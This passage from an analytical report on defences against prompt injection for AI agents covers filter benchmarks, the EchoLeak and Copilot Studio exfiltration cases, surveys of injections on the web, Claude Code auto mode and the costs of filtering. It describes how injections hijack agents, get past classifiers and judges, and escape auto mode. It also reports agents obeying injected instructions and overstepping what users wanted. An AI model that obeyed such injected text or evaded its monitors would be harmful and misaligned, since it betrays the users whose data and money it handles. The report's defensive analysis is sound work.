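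Even so, nobody has shown that PromptArmor fails, and there seems to be no published independent test of it against an attacker as strong as Nasr's. The three filters in Nasr's study whose design is public are all small classifiers, while PromptArmor uses a large general-purpose model that can compare an email with the user's request. A strong attacker might start by including a passage addressed to the judge, which increased a prompted judge's miss rate in Biswas's experiment. I would be surprised if the 0.34% figure stayed that low against such an attacker, but I can only guess how far it would rise.

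### The check that held

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, into a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds and rewrote whichever ones had revealed the most. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine configurations. The messages went directly into the chat, so this was direct injection.

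The configuration closest to a commercial firewall combined a phrase list with a language model that judged each incoming message. It failed completely in round 39, sooner than any other defence. A simple instruction telling the chatbot never to reveal credentials lasted until round 49, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277. Each figure comes from a single campaign, so the order may be partly due to chance. None of these defences had failed completely after 25 rounds.

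The only defence that never leaked was an output check, a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with all the other defences, and counted no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

That zero doesn't rule out leaks, because the researchers counted them by searching replies for the same kind of exact text that the check blocks. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, both the check and the count would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this sort of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

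They also understate how well the other defences did together. With every defence except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where one complete secret scores 0.30. No reply in that run contained a complete secret in plain form.

An output check suits this goal because the developer knows every secret in advance and code can search for each one. The wholesaler's list of approved accounts is also known in advance, and a check against it is harder to get around. A thief can get a disguised password past the search and decode it later, but the bank will only pay an account number in the proper format, which the code can compare with the list. Nobody could list every confidential remark in the company's correspondence, or every false statement that an injected email might put into a reply.

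### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a filter stops 99% of attacks (*p* = 1%) and an attacker sends a hundred emails (*k* = 100), the probability that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

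Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. Some targets are easier than others. Suppose half of all assistants follow 2% of injected emails and the other half follow none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 emails the attacker has succeeded against 87% of the weak assistants and none of the strong ones, or 43% overall. Attempts also tend to resemble each other, so a model that resists one wording will often resist the next. An operator who notices a run of failures can also block the sender.

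Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can make the next attempt better. In Deep and colleagues' campaigns, the attacker typically extracted almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in one round. An estimate of *p* from the early rounds would not have predicted this.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark from the ICML 2026 conference, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that attacking models succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on their first turn and in 8.3% to 19.0% when they had 15 rounds to adjust. Plain repetition could account for much of that increase, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time.

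In the same benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. The safest main model varied by scenario. Attacks succeeded at similar rates overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A wholesaler choosing between them would need to test both on its own tasks.

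### Figures from the model developers

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which can be compared with the formula. Its post *How we contain Claude across products* reports roughly 0.1% for one attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The other rows below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 system card (the developer's published account of a model's testing), and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

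| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same benchmark, so they are the only two models that can be ranked against each other. The measured rate is below the formula's in every row, although the one-attempt rate for Opus 4.7 is too heavily rounded to be sure in its case. The gap for Opus 4.5 is small after 10 attempts and large after 100, as one would expect if some scenarios are easy to break and others very hard.

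On the benchmark used to test both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For most businesses, changing the main model might therefore reduce the risk more than adding one of the small classifiers that Nasr tested.

Few of these figures separate the filters' effect from the model's own resistance. In November 2025, Anthropic published some that do, for a version of Claude that works in a web browser. Anthropic's internal attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques already known to work. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. Older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but newer ones lowered it to 1.4%. For three other Claude models, the success rate fell from between 12% and 14% to about 2%.

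This is the best published evidence that a filter can greatly help against a persistent attacker, but it comes from the company that built the filter. The newer safeguards also changed how the model behaves after a classifier flags something, so the classifiers may not account for all of the improvement. An attacker who relies on known techniques is also weaker than one who designs an attack specifically for the new classifiers.

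The Opus 4.6 system card shows a much smaller benefit. According to VentureBeat, safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Part of the difference may come from how success is counted, since Anthropic's browser figures are shares of individual attacks, and the same filter can look less effective when the attacker gets many attempts. Suppose a filter stops three quarters of the attacks that would have worked, cutting the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 0.5%. Over 10 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 18% to 5%. Over 200 attempts, it falls only from 98% to 63%.

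The setting can matter more than the filter or the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

Opus 5 has the lowest attack success rate so far. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The scenarios also cover only the attacks the testers thought of, and Opus 5 fell for the forged message markers that Edelman and colleagues tried later.

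## What deployed systems show

### Injections on public web pages

Anyone can put an injection on a website and wait for an AI assistant to read it. To find out what people try, Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive with 2 to 3 billion pages per snapshot, and published the results in April 2026. Software first picked out pages with phrases typical of injections. Most of these were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it. People checked the remaining passages.

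Most of the injections Google found on web pages were pranks, instructions on how to summarise the page, attempts to get assistants to recommend a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the absolute increase is unknown.

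For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and checked the 27,860 matches. Of these, 12,075 (43%) were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million addresses searched. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would have wrongly flagged about 12 million addresses, more than a thousand times the number of pages with injections.

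Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied another 3,312 injections. The table shows what all 15,387 were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or its output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
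| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators themselves wrote about 80% of the prompt injections found in Common Crawl, often to interfere with companies that collect web pages for AI. Almost all the injections openly told the model to drop its task, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

These results make real attacks look very crude, partly because of how both teams searched. They began by looking for known phrases, so they would have missed an instruction written as ordinary business text. Their samples also excluded email, and a website can show an injection to AI agents while showing crawlers a clean page. The surveys are good evidence that crude injections are common among those a phrase search can find, but they can't measure the share of more skilled attackers. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*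 reports that the security firm Forcepoint found shared templates on several domains, which suggests organised tools, although neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether 100 of the injections worked by having 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the software had reduced the page to plain text, and 8% for small models given plain text. It was 1.1% when the model received the page's code, which often shows that a passage is hidden. Some of that difference arose because the code was too long for some models to process. Even so, the wholesaler's software discards a useful clue when it removes the formatting from the supplier's email.

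In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the test can't measure how often such pages would cause harm. But most models resisted most of these injections without a filter, so a filter could add little protection against them.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered that an outsider could steal that data by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711.

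*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker's email stayed in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Copilot then followed the email's hidden instructions and included confidential details in its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. According to SC Media, the attacker could reach Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats.

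The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier because it read like an ordinary request to the employee. One of the small classifiers in Biswas's tests had failed in much the same way. Copilot's answer then got past two controls on outgoing links and images. These two failures are more surprising because the controls were fixed rules. A rule can reliably block every case it covers, but these rules did not cover every way data could leave.

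Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that a fix was ready by April, but engineers then found more vulnerabilities. It also reports that early attempts to block the attack's routes through the affected apps had failed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly lets customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Both changes limit what an injection can do even if the classifier misses it, but the second makes Copilot less useful to an employee who needs an answer from a supplier's email.

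Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak had not affected any customers, and Aim's own report, now on the website of Cato Networks (2025), mentions no known victims. The flaw was a real weakness in a deployed product, but only researchers are known to have used it. An employee would probably not have noticed an attack, because the email contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. Microsoft can look for signs of an attack in its service records, but it also has an interest in finding none.

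A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) explained that it tries to design products so that an injection can't harm the customer even if it works on the model, rather than relying on blocking every injection. For example, it limits which files Copilot can use, blocks known ways of sending data out, and has a person approve an email before it is sent.

### A flagged attack that still worked

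Microsoft also sells an injection detector, Prompt Shields, to other developers. Microsoft explains that when Prompt Shields detects an attack, the developer's application must block the prompt or take some other defensive action. If the application does neither, a detected attack can still succeed.

Something like this seems to have happened in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. Capsule Security found that text in a web form could make an agent look up customer records and email them to an attacker. Claw Times reports that Capsule told Microsoft about the flaw, CVE-2026-21520, in November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), which reproduces Microsoft's advisory data, gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

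Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* states that the built-in prompt shield flagged the anomaly but did not block what the agent did next. Claw Times gives the same account and attributes it to VentureBeat's report on Capsule's tests. Both accounts probably go back to those tests, and Microsoft's advisory data neither confirms nor contradicts them. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that the data left after the shield flagged the anomaly.

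Laboratory tests can hide this kind of failure. In Meta's test of LlamaFirewall, any alarm during a run counted as stopping the attack. That rule is reasonable if an alarm halts the agent, but it would have counted the Copilot Studio attack as stopped. If the wholesaler's filter only sends an alert to a dashboard, the assistant can pay the £4,800 before anyone reads it. A buyer should test the whole system by planting an injection and checking both whether the filter raises an alarm and whether the payment goes through.

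### What incident records leave out

The catalogue that lists EchoLeak records flaws, so a filter that works normally never appears in it. EchoLeak shows that one kind of email got past Microsoft's classifier, but not how many other injected emails the classifier had stopped. A filter that let through one known attack after 20 attempts would have the same incident record as a far better filter that let one through after 20 million.

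The records also omit thefts that nobody noticed, which makes filters look better than they are. An injection can tell the assistant not to mention it, as EchoLeak's did, and an accounts department may blame a wrong payment on human error. But an attacker who gives up on one company because of its filter and tries another leaves no record either, so the records don't count this benefit of filters.

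Some entries don't mention filters, so readers can't tell whether one examined the prompt. For example, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a Copilot flaw in which a specially made link could run a prompt and send out the user's data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026.

A security practitioner wrote in SC Media in 2026 that the best-known attacks were still mostly research demonstrations and that no large company had yet suffered a widely known catastrophe. Either effective filters or a lack of interest among criminals could explain this. Google leans towards the second explanation, noting that attackers weigh effort against reward and that until recently even a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents become more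 capable.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic has published error rates as well as incidents for Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a developer's computer. The agent originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two filters that replace most of those requests.

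The first filter checks tool results, such as web pages and files, before Claude reads them. If a passage looks like an injection, the filter adds a warning to be suspicious and keep to the user's request. It doesn't block the passage, so Claude still receives all of it.

The second filter, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, can block actions. It judges them before the software carries them out, except for low-risk ones such as searching files or editing the user's own project. The software gives it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out tool results and Claude's own explanations. An injection on a web page therefore can't reach this judge directly, unlike the added passage in Biswas's experiment. If a page persuades Claude to upload a file of passwords, the judge can block the upload because the user never asked for it, even without the injected text in its input.

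The drawback is that the judge often can't tell where a detail came from. If a fraudulent email gave the wholesaler's assistant new bank details for a supplier, the judge would see the employee's request and the payment, but not the email.

To save time, the judge first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it would have blocked.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out) |
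|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is the miss rate for overeager actions, not injections. These were real cases in which Claude went further than the user wanted, with no attacker involved, such as deleting something the user had not meant to delete. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The sample also had only 52 actions. If it was random, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

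The 5.7% miss rate is closer to what a buyer worried about injections needs to know, because attackers often try to send data out. But it measures only how often the judge misses this once the agent attempts it. Before the agent makes that attempt, an injection would have to get past the first filter, or succeed despite its warning, and then overcome Claude's own resistance.

After a block, Claude receives the reason and can try a safer method, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user.

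### How auto mode has done

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Opus 5 or two other Claude models.

This is weak evidence about auto mode because only 0.09% of attempts worked against the Claude models without it, which left the filters almost nothing to stop. The same test provides better evidence about OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when the model had full access to the computer, and 5.8% of the time with the reviewer. If nothing else differed between the two settings, the reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked. However,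 the attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to the reviewer, and OpenAI has since released a new version of it.

In a separate test, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real programming sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, though Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making the improvements. In a set of attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

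Anthropic also compared auto mode with the people it replaces. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The result is still a warning to any business that plans to have a person approve every doubtful action, because people who approve requests all day stop reading them.

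The evidence from everyday use mostly concerns Claude's own mistakes. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company, none of which involved an injection. One was an attempt to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. Without knowing how many of Gusto's blocks were correct, nobody can tell how much harm they prevented.

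On 26 August, less than two weeks after the change of default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an injection that got past auto mode using a series of steps that each looked reasonable. It made Claude Code with Opus 5 run an attacker's program in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five runs. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that these results don't contradict the earlier score of zero, because the 72 scenarios did not include Rehberger's attack. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that a skilled attacker could get past auto mode repeatedly. Willison (2026) adds that in a few cases auto mode made things worse by blocking Claude's own attempt to stop the harmful program.

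## What a filter costs in money, delay and false alarms

Small guard models are cheap to run, and the usual argument for them is that such a cheap filter may be worth running even if a skilled attacker can get past it. But dealing with a model's false alarms can cost many times more than running the model.

### The price of one check

Companies that rent out language models charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $0.10 per million input tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges $2 for GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives $10 for that model, the company's most capable. Trained classifiers can be cheaper still. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* offers the smaller version of Meta's classifier at $0.03. (Meta calls it the 22M version because it counts only the parameters in the main network.)

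| Guard model | Per million input tokens | One 2,000-token tool result | 50 tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | $0.03 | $0.00006 | $0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.0002 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $0.004 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.008 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $0.02 | $1.00 |

If the wholesaler's assistant did 100 runs a day, each with 50 tool results, on 250 working days, using Haiku as the guard would cost $250 a year and using Opus would cost $10,000.

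Suppose the assistant itself runs on Opus 5.5 and receives the 50 tool results one at a time. It needs everything it has read so far at each step, but Anthropic charges much less for text that the model has recently processed and stored. At current prices, the tool results would cost about $0.50 to process and store, and another $0.49 to reuse at later steps. A Haiku guard would add about 1% to that total, and an Opus guard about 40%.

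These figures exclude the guard's instructions and its answer. A judge that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would add $0.00015 per check on Haiku, nearly doubling the price, and $0.006 on Opus. A judge that receives the whole run at every step, as Meta's AlignmentCheck does, would process about 2.55 million tokens over the 50 steps instead of 100,000, although caching the earlier text would avoid most of the extra cost. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, but an agent needs the filter's verdict before it can continue.

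A cheap guard is also no bargain if it misses the attacks, as the smallest prompted model often did in the PromptArmor tests.

### How long a check takes

Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the document published with the larger version of its classifier, lists the time needed to scan 512 tokens on an A100, a data-centre processor, as 19.3 milliseconds for the small version and 92.4 for the large one. A 2,000-token tool result has to be split into at least four pieces, which Meta recommends scanning in parallel. Scanning four pieces one after another would take the large version about 370 milliseconds.

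Four guards have similar delays, though they do different jobs. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter language model that screens for injections and jailbreaks. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers for a simple classifier. AdvGuard, from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), tracks a series of messages to catch attempts to extract the system prompt. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) combines a phrase list with checks on the user's message, the retrieved text and the reply.

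The largest guard in this group belongs to Uber. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses a prompted Qwen3 model to keep its customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

| Guard | Typical delay | 99% of checks finish within | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 19 ms | – | A100, 512 tokens |
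| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 92 ms | – | A100, 512 tokens |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 14 ms | 38 ms | One request at a time |
| AdvGuard | 33 ms | 99 ms | 512 tokens |
| Reflex-Guard | 41 ms | 326 ms | Whole pipeline |
| Layered framework | 61 ms | – | A100, all layers |
| Uber's guardrail | 19–25 ms | 77–104 ms | One processor, up to 4,096 tokens |

These figures can't be used to rank the guards, because they were measured on different hardware and texts. When Datta and Rajasekar timed both versions of Prompt Guard 2 on their own benchmarks, each averaged about 16 milliseconds, and the nearly fivefold gap in Meta's figures disappeared. Buyers have to time a guard on their own hardware, with documents of the length they usually process. Rare slow checks also matter more to an agent than to a chatbot. If an agent's run includes 50 independent checks, there is a 39% chance that at least one is among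 the slowest 1%.

Large general-purpose models are much slower. In Datta and Rajasekar's tests, GPT-4o took 0.8 to 1.2 seconds per prompt, while most of their own classifiers took 16 to 39 milliseconds. Fifty checks in a row would take about 50 seconds with GPT-4o and one or two seconds with a classifier. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may be faster, but using a rented model also means sending the text and the verdict over a network. Pal and colleagues found that, because of this overhead, the OpenAI and Anthropic models they tried could not reliably answer within 100 milliseconds.

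A guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer because a language model generates text one token at a time. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a small guard that writes about 36 words of reasoning before its verdict. The guard took a median of 404 milliseconds per request, or 293 with faster software. Uber's much larger model produces a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input consists of the same instructions every time, so the software processes them once and reuses the result.

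A vendor might quote 37 milliseconds per text for the guard that writes out its reasoning, but that was the average when it processed 32 texts at a time. The figure is relevant to someone screening an archive overnight. An employee waiting for an answer to one email would still wait about 400 milliseconds.

### When the user has to wait

Pal and colleagues check each request before it reaches the agent and each reply before it reaches the customer, so both checks add to the customer's wait. The wholesaler could instead pass each email to the guard and the assistant at the same time, and hold back any reply or tool call until the guard returns a result. If the guard takes 20 milliseconds and the assistant takes two seconds to write a payment request, the check adds no delay. When the guard flags an email, the software discards the assistant's work, but the wholesaler still pays for it.

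This arrangement works only if the software holds back everything, including web searches, whose search terms can carry stolen data. It also suits blocking better than stripping, because once a filter removes a passage, the assistant has to start again from the cleaned text.

A check on an action can't start until the assistant has written the action, so the wholesaler will always wait for a check on a payment. But an agent makes payments far less often than it reads documents. A filter that only keeps a log can run afterwards, so it adds no delay.

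For a chatbot, the delay from a filter is usually modest compared with the main model's response time. The layered framework adds 61 milliseconds to replies that typically take 300 to 2,000 milliseconds, an increase of 3% to 20%.

### A million items and a hundred attacks

Suppose the wholesaler's filter checks a million emails and tool results, of which 100 contain an injection. If the filter misses 10% of attacks, it catches 90. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, it raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,090 alarms are therefore real.

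The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*],

where *p* is the share of items that are malicious, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and the result depends mostly on *f*.

| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
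| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The table keeps the miss rate at 10% throughout, which is generous, since a higher threshold normally misses more attacks.

Suppose a person reviews every alarm, taking two minutes each at $30 an hour, so each alarm costs $1. Checking a million items of 2,000 tokens each costs $200 with Haiku and $8,000 with Opus. If Haiku had a false-alarm rate of 1%, reviewing its alarms would cost about $10,090, bringing the total to about $10,290. If Opus had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the same miss rate, reviewing its alarms would cost about $1,090, bringing the total to about $9,090. Opus would then be cheaper overall, despite costing forty times as much to run. These error rates are invented, so the wholesaler would have to measure both models on its own mail to know which is cheaper.

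If the filter blocks content without human review, its false alarms disrupt users' work. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 tool results in a run, 39% of harmless runs would lose something the assistant needed. At a 0.1% rate, about 5% would.

Published false-alarm rates vary too much to plug into the formula. In Datta and Rajasekar's tests, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1% of the prompts labeled harmless in one collection and 52% in another. GPT-4o flagged 0.4% in the first and 53% in the second. Some of the second collection's labels are probably wrong, since two very different models both flagged about half of its prompts.

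Uber reports that its guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions in production. The fastest model that Pal and colleagues tried, with 3 billion parameters, was 14 milliseconds quicker than the one they chose, but it accepted only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with 99% to 100% for the chosen model. To keep delays predictable, Uber's system also rejects prompts above a maximum length before the model processes them, and these make up 2.1% of production traffic. If the application treats those rejections as blocks, they outnumber the model's false alarms.

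Adding rules to a filter can increase false alarms. On Pal and colleagues' benchmark, the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages when its instructions listed only what the agent may do. Adding a list of forbidden requests reduced the share of bad messages it missed from 4.7% to 2.0%, but raised the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked to 8.2%.

### Checking the suspicious items twice

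An operator can have a cheap model screen everything and a stronger one recheck only what the first flags. The first model can then flag generously, since its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a lost email.

For example, the wholesaler might set Haiku to flag anything faintly suspicious among its million items. Haiku flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 5% of the harmless items, or about 50,000. Opus rechecks the flagged items, confirms 90 of the 95 attacks, and clears all but 1% of the harmless ones, which leaves about 500 false alarms. The wholesaler pays about $600 for both models, compared with $8,000 to have Opus check everything.

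If the first model passes on a share *q* of all items, then

cost per item = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂

and

miss rate = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two models' costs per check, *m*₁ is the first model's miss rate, and *m*₂ is the second model's miss rate on the attacks it receives. In the example, *m*₁ is 5% and *m*₂ is 5 out of 95, which gives 10%.

The five attacks that Haiku missed never reach Opus, so even a perfect second model would leave the miss rate at 5%. An attacker who can reliably fool the cheap model doesn't have to fool the expensive one. The wholesaler could lower Haiku's threshold and pay for more rechecks, but this helps only if the attacks score a little higher than ordinary mail. Many of the attacks in Biswas's tests scored close to zero, so a threshold low enough to catch them would send nearly everything to the second model.

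The second model can also let a real attack through, as happened with some of the dangerous actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The harmless emails it receives already looked suspicious, so its false-alarm rate may be higher on them than on ordinary mail.

Most items need only the first check. If that check takes 50 milliseconds, the second takes one second, and one item in twenty needs both, the average delay is 100 milliseconds, but the items that need both are delayed by more than a second.

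### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

The most detailed public figures on overhead come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These defend against jailbreaks, not prompt injection, and particularly against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

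In that system, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless text or having the model answer in code words. The researchers replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer alongside the prompt, but it cost 50% more to run. To cut the cost, they added a first stage that was a third as expensive and passed about 10% of the traffic on to that classifier.

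If the second classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, this arrangement costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, a saving of a bit more than half. Cunningham and colleagues report a much larger, 5.4-fold saving, but part of it came from newer models and more efficient software. An updated second classifier would have cut the cost to a third on its own.

In the final version, the first stage was a probe on the main model's hidden states. The main model computes these anyway, so the probe added very little computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores.

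| System | Computation (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Adding the first stage didn't measurably weaken the defence, but the last three rates are based on two, five and one serious jailbreaks, too few to compare the systems reliably. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. However, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in their own comparison, so the redesign lowered the rate by much less than the 0.38% figure suggests.

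The 3.5 in the table is relative to the old classifiers, not to the main model. If the old system still added about 24% to the main model's computation, the new one would add less than 1%. A company that can read the main model's hidden states could then filter with little extra computation. The wholesaler can't read them because it rents its model.

The low refusal rate is also less likely to hold for an accounts mailbox, where an injected payment request looks much like a genuine one.

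### Upkeep, privacy and deliberate alarms

Filters need maintenance because both attacks and legitimate work change. Meta recommends retraining Prompt Guard on examples from the operator's own application, which somebody has to collect and label. Pal and colleagues avoid most retraining by editing the written list of what each agent may do, but they test each edit on three sets of examples, have a person review it, run it on live traffic without letting it block anything, and then introduce it gradually. They describe this as an ongoing process. A small firm without security staff would probably have to pay a vendor to do it.

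A rented guard also receives a copy of whatever it checks. If the wholesaler's assistant runs on Claude and its guard runs at Groq, Anthropic and Groq both receive the supplier's bank details, and the wholesaler has a second contract to manage and a second place where the data could leak. Using a guard from the main model's provider avoids involving another company. So does running an open model such as Prompt Guard on the wholesaler's own server, though someone has to maintain the server. Restricting where a provider processes the data can also cost more. Anthropic, for example, charges 10% extra to keep processing in the United States. Reviewing alarms creates another privacy problem, because employees have to read other people's mail.

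An attacker can also set off alarms on purpose. If the wholesaler's filter blocks any email that contains a well-known injection phrase, someone who adds the phrase to a shared thread can block every later reply that quotes it. If the software also bars senders after repeated alarms, forged emails in a supplier's name could cut off the real supplier. Removing the phrase instead of blocking the whole email limits this damage.

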